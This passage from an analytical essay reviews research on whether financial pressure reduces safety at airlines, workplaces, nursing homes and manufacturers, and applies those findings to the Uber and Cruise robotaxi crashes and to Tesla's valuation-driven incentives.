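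Rose's estimate of b was −0.97. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) therefore had about 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The margin of error just included zero, but the effect became larger and more precise when she compared each airline only with itself in other years. Bad management can't easily explain that, unless its quality changed along with the airline's profits. Rapid expansion still could, if it reduced profits one year and led to accidents the next.

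The effect came mainly from the smaller airlines in the sample. For them, the same improvement in margin went with roughly 15–20% fewer accidents, while the largest airlines showed no clear effect. Accidents were too rare to rule out chance as the cause of this difference, so Rose also looked at incidents, which are hazards that end without serious harm. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4–8% fewer reported incidents. Large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable, though this may reflect more honest reporting. Rose suggests that large airlines may differ from small ones because they can raise money more easily, or because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airline safety, watches them more closely.

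Earlier studies had found little connection between airlines' finances and their accidents, but they covered few airlines over short periods. Even in Rose's larger sample, the average airline had a fatal accident only about once every six years, so a small study could easily miss a 7% difference.

A later study by Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. Lower profit therefore did not always mean less safety. An accident was 7% less likely for every 10% by which an airline's results were above or below its profit goal. Airlines close to their goal were most at risk, perhaps because a small saving could still decide whether they met it. An airline far below its goal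 may have stopped trying to reach it that year.

In *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (2013), Phillips and Sertsios found that airlines in financial distress mishandled more baggage and had fewer on-time arrivals, but that quality improved in bankruptcy compared with distress. American bankruptcy law holds off creditors while a company reorganizes, so a bankrupt airline may be under less immediate pressure for cash than one struggling to avoid bankruptcy. Mishandled baggage is a poor guide to crash risk, because airlines have much stronger reasons to protect maintenance than baggage handling.

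### When money arrives or disappears by accident

Cohn and Wardlaw had far more data, because workplace injuries are much more common than plane crashes. They used 43,721 annual records from the US workplaces of 2,251 companies from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation, or 22% of its assets, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. The average workplace had 353 employees and about 15 injuries a year, so the increase amounts to a little less than one extra injury per workplace.

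That result comes from comparing each workplace with itself over time, so it doesn't just reflect foundries borrowing more than software companies. Injuries also didn't rise before debt did, so they probably weren't causing the borrowing. Cohn and Wardlaw still warn against treating the result as strong evidence of cause and effect, because something else could have changed at the company at the same time.

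Cohn and Wardlaw then looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 Congress let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Companies with foreign profits received a windfall.
- Credit dried up in late 2007. Companies that happened to have a lot of debt falling due had trouble replacing it.
- Oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008, then fell to the $40s. This changed how much oil companies could spend on their other businesses, such as chemical plants.

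For each event, the researchers matched affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones. Their estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduces the injury rate by 8.4–11.9%. The effect was stronger in companies with more debt. The oil test is the weakest because it includes only 19 companies. But the three events affected largely different companies, so another explanation would have to account for the same pattern in all three.

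Safety spending is easy to cut because the savings are immediate, while the benefits of the spending take time to appear. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, partly blamed a decision not to replace a worn valve because of pressure to cut costs.

However, an earlier study by Filer and Golbe (2003) found that companies with more debt had fewer violations of federal workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small, that the study did not compare each company with itself over time, and that inspectors may miss the cuts that lead to injuries. These objections are reasonable, but debt could also force managers to run a tighter and safer operation.

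*Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, had more frequent and more severe recalls. The financial crisis appears to have affected products too, since companies with more debt due when it began were more likely to have a recall. The researchers got similar results from two sudden drops in cash flow that hit whole industries, which makes it less likely that bad management explains the pattern.

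Recall figures are more relevant to premature launches than workplace injury figures are, because a recall often means that a fault got past testing and reached customers. But they don't separate products that went on sale too early from products that a factory later began to make badly. They also depend on somebody noticing the fault and the company admitting it, so a company that hides defects can look safe.

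### Profit targets and stock options

A company can be under financial pressure without being short of cash. Missing a profit forecast by one cent once cost eBay 22% of its share price, according to Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). Caskey and Ozel studied listed companies that met or barely beat stock analysts' profit forecasts, since many such companies have strained to do so.

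About one worker in 24 was injured at companies that just met earnings forecasts, compared with one in 27 at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably, according to OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety*, which puts the difference at 5–15% after allowing for other factors. The data cover 868 companies and more than 35,000 annual workplace records, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. The extra injuries were associated with higher output per worker and with cuts in discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision.

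The difference was smaller in heavily unionized industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a bad safety record can put at risk. Caskey and Ozel think that managers under pressure lose sight of safety and that these conditions remind them of it. The study has no equivalent of the 2004 tax windfall, though, so it shows only a correlation. Companies that barely meet their forecasts may differ from others in ways the data don't capture.

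The pressure seems to come from a target nearly within reach, which fits Madsen's finding about airlines. Attention from analysts doesn't appear harmful in itself. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at companies with more analyst coverage, especially where unions or the company's own controls were weak. Managers at these companies were also more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors.

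Stock options give a chief executive a different reason to take risks, because they pay off if the share price rises and cost the holder nothing if it falls. Wowak, Mannor and Wowak studied 386 chief executives who ran listed companies regulated by the Food and Drug Administration between 2004 and 2011. Gilroy (2015) reports in *Throwing caution to the wind* that companies that paid a larger share of the chief executive's compensation in options over two years were more likely to have a recall afterwards. Raising that share from 25% to 75% increased the probability of a recall by 35%, according to a press article quoted in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016).

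A board that wants bold decisions may both grant its chief executive options and approve riskier products, so the options themselves might have little effect. The link was strongest for recently appointed chief executives and almost absent for founders, perhaps because founders want to protect what they have built. This is somewhat reassuring about startups, many of which are still run by their founders, but the founders in this sample ran listed companies whose products were already regulated. A founder whose company is almost out of money may behave differently.

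### Owners and lenders who want their money soon

Private-equity firms buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them within a few years. Venture capital funds also need to sell their stakes, so private equity's record is a test of how impatient owners affect safety.

The most alarming results come from nursing homes. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied about 12,400 for-profit American homes from 2000 to 2017, including 1,674 bought by private-equity firms. They counted deaths among 4.2 million short-stay patients during the stay and for 90 days afterwards. In a simple before-and-after comparison with other homes, deaths rose by an estimated 2% after a purchase.

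That figure is probably too low, because the homes began taking healthier patients after the purchase. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used the fact that patients tend to choose a home nearby. Two equally ill patients may live near different homes, only one of which is owned by private equity. Where they live affects which home they choose, but shouldn't otherwise affect their chance of dying. Comparing such patients raised the estimate to 11%, or one or two extra deaths per hundred patients.

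The homes also changed in ways that could explain the deaths. Nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. Interest payments more than tripled, and quality declined mainly at homes with larger debts. But the homes employed more registered nurses, and some patients may have benefited slightly from the change of owner.

An early draft, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, estimated the increase at 10% and the total at 20,150 deaths over twelve years. The version Gupta and colleagues published in 2024 gives 11%. Both figures depend heavily on the distance method, as the gap between 2% and 11% shows. The buyers also preferred larger homes in cities, so the result may not apply to a typical home.

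Other researchers have found less harm. Huang and Bowblis used a similar distance method on five nursing home chains in Ohio and found little evidence that quality fell, but they studied long-term residents and did not look at deaths. Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta found that private-equity owners increased nurse staffing where homes faced strong competition and reduced it where they did not. During the Covid-19 pandemic, private-equity homes did as well as others or better.

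Private-equity ownership may even make ordinary workplaces safer. Cohn and Wardlaw's later research with Nicole Nestoriak found that injury rates fell significantly at companies that private-equity firms bought. A company that leaves the stock market no longer has quarterly forecasts to meet, which may explain the decline. Nursing homes are unusual because an owner can reduce quality without losing much income. Their patients are often too ill to judge the care or move elsewhere, and the government provides about 75% of the revenue.

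Lenders can also make companies less safe. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety got worse after companies broke the terms of their loans and creditors gained more control. In the hurricane study, creditors who took control stopped companies from moving into riskier businesses. Both results make sense if the lender wants repayment soon, because such a lender will block an expensive, risky project and also cut the training budget.

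### From upkeep to a launch date

These studies mostly measure how well companies maintain safety once they are operating. A robotaxi company also has to maintain safety by repairing sensors, training safety drivers and employing enough remote staff to help cars that get stuck. If it is short of money, it may well cut back on this work, as the nursing homes cut back on assistants.

Taking the monitor out of the car also saves wages, but it is a deliberate step that the engineers, the board and often a regulator will discuss beforehand. A factory manager, by contrast, may postpone one repair after another without ever deciding to make the plant more dangerous. If financial pressure works mainly by making managers forget about safety, as Caskey and Ozel suggest, it should have less influence on a decision as visible as removing the monitors. But the visibility won't help much if the pressure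 works by making a delay unaffordable.

A startup with plenty of investors' money also differs from the companies that showed the largest effects. Cohn and Wardlaw found that injuries rose with debt, but found no link with cash balances when they compared each workplace with itself over time. A company with $1 billion in the bank and no debt may lose money every month without having to cut anything. It starts to resemble the companies in these studies only as its cash runs low.

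Bird's losses are also far outside the range that the studies cover. Its loss was almost as large as its revenue, so its margin was roughly 100 percentage points below break-even. For a difference that large, Rose's formula gives an accident rate about 2.6 times as high, but her airlines' margins varied by only a few points, so the estimate is very unreliable. Bird's investors had also agreed to fund heavy losses for a time, whereas an airline's losses usually result from a bad year.

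The findings about targets are more useful here, because milestone funding also gives a startup a target to reach. If startups behave like Madsen's airlines, the risk is highest when the system is almost ready and the deadline is close, because a company two years from a working product can't meet the deadline by cutting a few tests.

The cancer-drug study in the previous section is a closer match than any of these, because it followed young companies deciding whether to take an unproven product to the next stage. A shortage of cash did not cause their hurry, so more money might not have prevented it.

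Differences of 5–15% also can't show how much harm an early launch could do. In the launch example, launching at once made a disastrous failure four times as likely as waiting a year, and none of these studies measures a decision with such a large effect on risk. Profits had little clear effect on accidents at the largest airlines, and profit targets did less damage where injuries were expensive for the employer. These findings suggest that investor pressure should matter less where a regulator sees the crash data and can withdraw a permit, and more where only the company knows how often its system fails.

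## Did investor pressure contribute to the Uber and Cruise crashes?

Uber and Cruise were both in a hurry before their worst crashes, and money was part of the reason. But the main investigations did not examine investors' role, and most of the evidence about it comes from anonymous employees. The financial link is clearer at Cruise, which had a funding contract that paid out when it launched and revenue targets it could meet only with a far larger fleet. Even at Cruise, the desire to beat Waymo explains much of the same behavior.

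### Uber's losses and deadlines

On March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had its largest operating loss in 2017, and investors were looking forward to its stock-market listing. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reports that many observers thought the company's future depended on driverless cars.

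Meanwhile, the self-driving unit was adding to Uber's losses. Business Insider, which spoke to seven current and former employees, reported in 2018 that the unit was spending $600 million a year, and perhaps closer to $1 billion. Dara Khosrowshahi considered closing it after he became Uber's chief executive in 2017, but kept it after talking to Eric Meyhofer, who ran it. The most direct reported link between Uber's losses and its hurry comes from a New Yorker profile quoted in Jalopnik's *Uber Wanted To Put You In A Driverless Car*. The magazine paraphrased Meyhofer as saying the question was whether Uber could make a self-driving vehicle "quickly and cheaply enough to solve Uber's revenue problems."

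Uber's self-driving unit had three deadlines in 2018. Khosrowshahi was due to take a test ride in April, and managers planned a big public demonstration for the end of the year. Khosrowshahi told the New Yorker after the crash that the unit had also been working toward a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018. Uber's stated goal for the service had been mid-2019.

Uber's cars were far from ready. They were struggling to drive 13 miles without their human monitor intervening, according to Matousek's summary of New York Times reporting, *Uber employees were reportedly panicking to give their new CEO a glitch-free ride*. In California in 2017, Waymo reported more than 5,500 miles per intervention and General Motors (GM) about 1,200. Companies drive on different roads and may count interventions differently, but those differences can hardly explain why Waymo's figure was more than 400 times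 Uber's.

### Two safety decisions at Uber

Until the fall of 2017, Uber's test cars carried two operators. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, while the other noted the software's mistakes on a laptop. Uber then installed a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person. Some employees warned managers that a person alone would find it harder to stay alert. After the crash, Uber said the second operator had been there to collect feedback, not to keep the car safe.

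The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, disagreed. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) points out that a second person could spot a hazard and remind the first to watch the road. The lone operator now had to look away from the road at times to use the tablet.

Uber probably did not switch from two operators per test car to one to save on wages. It had 254 operators in Tempe. If each cost $60,000 a year, hiring another 254 would have cost about $15 million, or 2.5% of a $600 million budget. Uber told the NTSB that the change allowed it to run more test cars, and its total test mileage rose from one million in September 2017 to over three million by the time of the crash. The change let Uber collect miles faster because it did not first have to hire and train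 more people.

The other decision was to have the software wait one second before doing anything when avoiding a crash would take very hard or sudden braking. Uber called this delay "action suppression". It gave the software time to check that the danger was real and the operator time to take over, but the car didn't warn the operator that the delay had begun. If the car could no longer avoid the crash after that second, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe. Uber had also turned off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the two companies' radars might interfere with each other.

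Business Insider's account suggests a commercial motive for turning off the car's emergency maneuvers. In November 2017, a member of the product team asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride at the year-end demonstration. Two days later, engineers announced the change by email. One employee noted that it might also make the ride smoother. The engineers' stated reason was that sudden maneuvers could themselves cause a crash. This was a real danger. Employees said the software sometimes mistook the shadows of branches for moving objects, though Uber denied that the cars stopped for them.

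There was a sensible argument for limiting the braking of a car that detected objects that weren't there. But the limits made the car depend on its operator in an emergency, only weeks after Uber had removed one of the two operators.

Robbie Miller, a manager in the unit, warned about the software and the operators five days before the crash. The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* reports that he emailed Meyhofer and six other executives and lawyers, including the head of software. He wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator or the technology. He also proposed putting a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

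Miller complained that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February and that Uber's cars shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles (Sherman, 2018, *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*). That is roughly 17 times the crash rate of human drivers, even when the human rate includes an estimate of unreported crashes. The comparison is unfair to Uber if Miller was counting scrapes too small to appear in any such estimate, but he thought the rate was bad enough to tell seven senior people about it.

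### The crash in Tempe

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk, when the car approached at about 44 miles per hour. Its sensors detected her in plenty of time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data.

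| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle and soon predicts that it will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | The classification returns to "other", and the software plans to steer around her |
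| 1.2 | The software classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer around, and the one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the car begins to slow gently |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. The delay had only a small effect on that speed, because Uber also limited how quickly the brakes could build up force. By a rough calculation, a car that started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within those limits, would still have hit her at about 35 miles per hour. A car that braked as hard as the road allowed from the same moment would have almost stopped.

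An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start braking and prevent the crash. But the operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the trip looking down. She looked up about one second before the impact.

The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It named Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors, and blamed all three on an "inadequate safety culture". Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. It filmed its operators but rarely watched the videos, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in the previous year. The NTSB also found that Herzberg's drug use might have affected her judgment, and that Arizona had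 not supervised the tests properly.

A supervised test needs little evidence that the software is safe, because the operator can correct it. Uber's test was premature mainly because the company had little evidence that its operators were correcting the software. The death also suggests a failure of the harm test. At the human drivers' rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the chance of any death in three million miles is about 3%. This somewhat overstates the evidence against Uber, because several companies were testing cars and a crash at any of them would have attracted the same attention.

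### Was Uber's hurry about money?

The NTSB's analysis and findings do not mention investors, funding or launch deadlines. The omission is only weak evidence that they played no part. The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent others, and it doesn't assign blame. It recorded that Uber wanted more test cars on the road but did not ask why Uber wanted them so soon.

The employees who spoke to Business Insider said the unit hurried partly because managers feared that Khosrowshahi would close it, ending jobs that paid senior engineers over $400,000 a year and directors around $1 million. Some employees received bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, and one former engineer said that "everything that drives bad behaviors was the bonus structure." Uber replied that only a few people had such bonuses and that it had since abolished them. It also conceded that some of its measures of progress had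 created "perverse incentives." One such measure, the number of miles a car drove without human help, could discourage an operator from taking over.

These incentives were financial, but none came directly from an investor. Khosrowshahi's doubts about the unit were related to Uber's losses, since he worried about the billions it would need. But a profitable company might also have threatened to cancel an expensive project far behind its rivals, and its managers might have responded the same way.

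Uber's conduct after the crash also suggests that its losses did not determine how it tested. It returned to public roads in December 2018 with two operators in each car, a camera system that alerted them when they looked away, and a top speed of 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Uber was still under heavy financial pressure, since it lost $3 billion that year and was five months from going public. But after the crash, it had much more to lose from carelessness, and Pennsylvania had introduced a review of companies' safety plans.

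### Cruise's milestone and revenue targets

Cruise was a startup with 40 engineers when GM bought a majority of it in 2016. By 2023 it had nearly 4,000 employees, and GM owned 80% of it and had put in more than $10 billion, according to *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to ...* (Mathews, 2024). Understanding AI's *Kyle Vogt exits Cruise, leaving Waymo as the clear robotaxi leader* reports that GM lost about $2 billion on Cruise in 2022. In the year to the fall of 2023, GM spent an average of $588 million a quarter on Cruise, 42% more than a year earlier, according to a New York Times report excerpted on Slashdot. Most of these losses came from developing the technology and running a small fleet, not from selling rides below cost.

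Some of Cruise's funding also depended on a milestone. In 2018 SoftBank agreed to invest $2.25 billion, but would withhold $1.35 billion until the cars were ready for commercial use. In February 2022 Cruise opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco and announced that it had met the milestone. In March GM bought SoftBank's stake and invested the $1.35 billion itself.

Cruise and GM had also given investors ambitious revenue targets of $1 billion by 2025 and $50 billion by 2030. Revenue would have to more than double every year for five years to get from the first target to the second. If a robotaxi brings in $300 a day in fares, Cruise would need about 9,000 of them to meet the 2025 target. At the end of 2022, it had 70 on the road in San Francisco.

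### Launching and expanding in San Francisco

Dan Ammann, Cruise's chief executive, left at the end of 2021 after disagreeing with Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, about when Cruise should list its shares. Kyle Vogt, a Cruise co-founder, replaced him, and within two months members of the public were riding in Cruise's driverless cars. A commentator on the blog Apperceptive guessed that Cruise had chosen Vogt because he promised to bring in paying passengers. No one has confirmed this, but under either account, the change of leadership just before the launch involved a question about investors' money.

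Employees disagreed about whether the cars were ready. One told Mathews they were not, and described cars that froze in the middle of intersections and failed to detect objects close to the ground. Another thought Cruise had tried "a little bit too early". A third said the company had tested the cars thoroughly, with billions of miles of simulation and tens of thousands of miles with human drivers, and that in 2022 it reduced or stopped the fleet over even small problems.

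In May 2022 someone claiming to work at Cruise sent an anonymous letter to the California Public Utilities Commission, which was deciding whether to let the company charge for driverless rides. The Drive's *Tipster Claims Cruise Self-Driving Taxis Launched Too Soon, Still Have Big Problems* quotes the writer as saying that employees generally didn't think Cruise was ready to launch, but there was "fear of admitting this because of expectations from leadership and investors." The letter described cars that stalled, sometimes in groups, and blocked the street until someone towed them. The commission granted the permit about two weeks later.

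The letter is the only evidence in either case in which a purported insider explicitly says that investors made people reluctant to admit a system wasn't ready. It is weak evidence, though, because the Wall Street Journal could not verify that the writer worked at Cruise, according to Smart Cities Dive. Cruise cited a survey of about 2,000 employees in which 94% agreed that safety was a top priority, according to InsideEVs. That result doesn't really contradict the letter, because employees can believe their company cares about safety and still think it is launching too soon.

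Cruise's expansion sped up in 2023. According to Mathews's sources, Vogt became intensely focused on growth, and Cruise set an internal goal of $150 million in annual revenue by the end of the year. One person said that Vogt was making decisions about deployment "on the fly at night". Cruise was offering limited service in Phoenix, Austin, Houston, Dallas and Miami, and preparing to enter Nashville, Japan and Dubai.

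In the short term, this expansion increased Cruise's losses. Each car cost $150,000 to $200,000, so at $300 a day in fares it would take 16 to 22 months to earn back its purchase price. Michigan Public (2023) also relays reports that remote workers had to intervene every 2.5 to 5 miles, and that internal documents showed the cars had trouble detecting children. Even if Cruise had reached its $150 million goal, that would have covered only about 6% of what GM was spending on it. More cars could help persuade GM and other investors that the business would eventually be huge, even though they couldn't make it profitable any time soon.

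### The crash of October 2, 2023

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and drove away. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then pulled toward the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She was seriously injured but survived.

The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to find the technical cause, concluded that the robotaxi had correctly detected both the woman and the Nissan before the first collision. But the robotaxi's software classified its own collision with her as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. An error in its map contributed to the pullover, because the car was already in the outermost lane.

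This was a rare sequence of events, and another year of supervised testing might never have produced it. But a monitor in the car would probably have realized someone was underneath and stopped it from moving. Cruise's remote staff could not intervene in time, because the car had already begun to pull over when they saw a three-second video. The decision to remove the monitors therefore mattered more to this crash than any particular software fault, and the 2023 expansion made such rare events more likely.

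Whether Cruise's launch was premature depends on the test. Cruise's early published data suggested that its cars were safer than human drivers, so the launch may have passed the harm test. But that data was weak evidence about rare and severe failures. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided that the cars were "not safe for the public's operation" and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, hours after Barra had promoted the company's expansion plans to stock analysts.

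The DMV also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise employees had tried to show officials the full video the day after the crash, but they didn't mention the dragging, and connection problems interrupted the video in several meetings. Members of the safety and engineering teams had asked whether Cruise should take its cars off the road. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, replied that the data didn't justify it.

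Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm's lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. According to the summary Cruise published, they did not find that the company had set out to deceive regulators. They blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, bad coordination, an "us versus them" attitude toward officials and a failure to understand the company's duty to be open with them.

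The review covered the crash and how Cruise dealt with regulators and reporters afterward, while Exponent examined the technical cause. The review did not investigate whether Cruise had launched too early, why it was expanding so fast or what its investors had asked for. Those questions needed another investigation, and neither Cruise nor GM had much reason to commission one.

### Did SoftBank's money or GM's expectations hurry Cruise?

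The SoftBank contract could have influenced the launch in February 2022. A payment of $1.35 billion would cover about eight months of Cruise's losses at that year's rate. Cruise also declared that it had met the milestone months before it could charge for driverless rides, as one would expect if it were trying to satisfy the contract as early as possible.

But the contract cannot explain Cruise's faster expansion in 2023. GM had bought SoftBank out a year and a half before the crash, so Cruise was no longer working toward that payment. GM was also willing to replace the money immediately, so delaying the launch might not have left Cruise short of cash. Cruise's managers may not have known this when they chose the launch date.

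After March 2022, the financial pressure came mainly from GM. According to Understanding AI, it was already hard to get GM to fund such losses when Vogt was promising $1 billion in revenue in 2025, and it would be harder without that promise. Two people who worked at Cruise told Mathews that they sensed GM was watching them. One described the mood as "GM expects us to produce. We have to get on the road." The same person immediately added that people thought Waymo was better than Cruise, so pressure from GM and pressure to compete with Waymo were evidently hard to separate, even for people inside Cruise.

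GM executives held four of the seven seats on Cruise's board, and Cruise regularly reported its mileage and serious incidents to them, but GM left Vogt to run the company day to day and deal with regulators. An owner can create pressure without asking anyone to launch an unsafe car if it approves a target, pays for the growth and leaves someone else to decide how to reach the target.

### Competition, temperament and weak regulation

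Competition explains a great deal in both cases. Google began working on driverless cars in 2009, years before Uber. The New York Times reporter who broke the story of Uber's troubles told Cheddar that the company was "racing to catch up". Cruise was trying to stay ahead of Waymo. In 2023 San Francisco was the only city in the world with two rival driverless taxi services, according to *How GM's Cruise robotaxi bet derailed, turned into industry cautionary tale* (Parker, Guerrero and Melendez, 2025). The New York Times reported that Vogt wanted to dominate Waymo the way Uber had come to dominate Lyft.

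Competition alone does not explain that comparison. Uber came to dominate Lyft by spending investors' money on growth for years, and Vogt could hope to do the same only with an owner willing to pay for it. Waymo faced the same competition in the same city but expanded more cautiously, so competition did not force every company to move at Cruise's speed.

Vogt's temperament may account for part of the difference. Wansley, who cowrote *Venture Predation*, called him "a guy who is willing to take risks" and thought this explained both Cruise's success and its mistakes. Vogt also seems to have believed that speed would save lives; he talked about deaths from drunk driving at almost every company meeting. He was already rich from selling two companies for about $1 billion each, so he did not personally need Cruise's next payment. But Cruise's board, which GM controlled, had put him in charge.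 If the board wanted someone who would move fast, its impatience affected the cars partly through his temperament.

A founder's personality is a poor explanation for the Tempe crash, because Travis Kalanick had left Uber nine months earlier and his successor, Khosrowshahi, was a hired chief executive whose reputation rested on cleaning up the company. Bad management is a better explanation. Employees described teams in Pittsburgh and San Francisco that despised each other, and engineers who did not know which features their colleagues had turned off. A unit like that could have run dangerous tests even with unlimited money and no deadline. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, suggested more simply that managers removed the second operator because the tests seemed to be going well and they had become complacent, but that is hard to reconcile with Miller's email.

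Weak regulation in Arizona made Uber's tests there possible. When Uber's cars ran red lights in San Francisco in December 2016, regulators there quickly stopped the tests. Arizona did not require companies testing with an operator on board to apply for permission or submit a safety plan. Uber was the same loss-making company in both places, so the difference in what it could do came from the regulators. But regulation does not explain why Uber was in a hurry.

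California's stricter rules did not prevent the Cruise crash either. The state issued permits despite the anonymous letter, and Cruise expanded despite complaints from San Francisco officials about cars blocking traffic and emergency vehicles. But the DMV was able to stop the service three weeks after the crash, and losing the permit hurt Cruise far more than paying damages did. Cruise settled with the injured woman for $8 million to $12 million, less than GM spent on the company in two days.

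On the available evidence, rushing contributed to both crashes. Uber used a single operator because it was in a hurry, and the best-documented reasons for that hurry were fear of being shut down and competition with Waymo. Investors' need for a return was at most a distant cause. At Cruise, GM's expectations and the revenue targets probably pushed the company to grow faster, but it is uncertain whether Vogt would have gone much slower without them.

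### GM closes the robotaxi business

Vogt resigned in November 2023, and Cruise laid off about a quarter of its staff. GM cut Cruise's annual budget by $1 billion and gave a new chief safety officer the power to veto any expansion. In spring 2024, Cruise announced that it would resume testing in Phoenix with people behind the wheel and planned to map each city again before offering any driverless rides.

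In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business because of the time and money needed to build it up and the growing competition. It moved the work to driver-assistance systems for its own cars. GM was profitable and could have kept funding Cruise, or it could have demanded a quick relaunch to recover some of the more than $10 billion it had spent. Instead, it accepted the loss, as Uber had when it sold its self-driving unit four years earlier.

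## Can a high share price create the same pressure at Tesla?

Tesla has put robotaxis on the road without large losses to recover. It makes a profit overall, and its robotaxis carry too few passengers to lose it much money. But investors value the company for the profits they expect from robotaxis and humanoid robots, so disappointing news about either can cost shareholders far more in a day than Uber lost in its worst year. If the risk of such a fall in the share price also leads to early launches, subsidized losses aren't needed to explain them.

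### A small profit and a huge valuation

Tesla's net income in the third quarter of 2026 was $787 million, 43% less than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Tesla's Q3 net profit falls 43 pct* (2026). Its operating income was $718 million, or 2.6% of revenue. Tesla attributed the fall mainly to spending on AI and other research, stock-based pay, and lower income from regulatory credits. It ended the quarter with $45.4 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to 苏's *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”* (2026). Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) shows that the company spent $1.1 billion more than it took in during the second quarter. At that rate, the $45.4 billion would last about ten years.

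Robotaxis hardly affect these figures. By July 2026 paying passengers had traveled 2.5 million miles in them. If Tesla had lost $5 on every mile, it would have lost $12.5 million in total, or about an hour's revenue. Monitors' wages are also small for a company this size. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, put the fleet at roughly 1,000 vehicles in its *ODI Resume* (2026). Two monitors per car at $60,000 each would cost $120 million a year, less than 0.3% of Tesla's cash.

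Tesla's market value was about $1.68 trillion on December 3, 2026, according to *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026). That is about 520 times its net income over the previous four quarters. At 20 times its income, a more ordinary valuation, Tesla would be worth about $64 billion. Most of the other $1.6 trillion reflects what investors expect from businesses that have barely started.

### How pressure from a share price differs from pressure from losses

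A company that runs out of cash may have to close. A fall in its share price doesn't reduce its cash, but it makes shareholders poorer, including managers and employees who own shares. The company also raises less money if it sells new shares. Tesla has no urgent need to sell shares, but it is discussing a merger with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. If the two companies merge by exchanging shares, a lower Tesla share price could leave Tesla's shareholders with a smaller part of the combined company.

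These pressures also favor different kinds of launch. To cut its losses, a company has to remove the monitors from much of its fleet, but to support its share price, it only has to convince investors that it will be able to remove them later. A few cars without monitors and a confident forecast may be enough. Pressure from a share price may therefore produce exaggerated promises and small, well-publicized launches rather than a rapid expansion.

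A high share price can also make a company more careful. If a serious crash reduced Tesla's value by 10%, shareholders would lose about $168 billion, or 1,400 times the yearly cost of the monitors in the example. Shareholders who plan to stay for ten years therefore have a strong reason to wait for good news, though those who plan to sell next month may still prefer it now.

### Promises and the share price

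In July 2025 Musk said that Tesla's robotaxis would be available to half the US population by the end of the year. By October, according to VectorShift's summary of an investor call, he expected to reach only 8–10 metropolitan areas by year-end, and to remove the safety drivers from at least large parts of Austin. Tesla missed those targets too.

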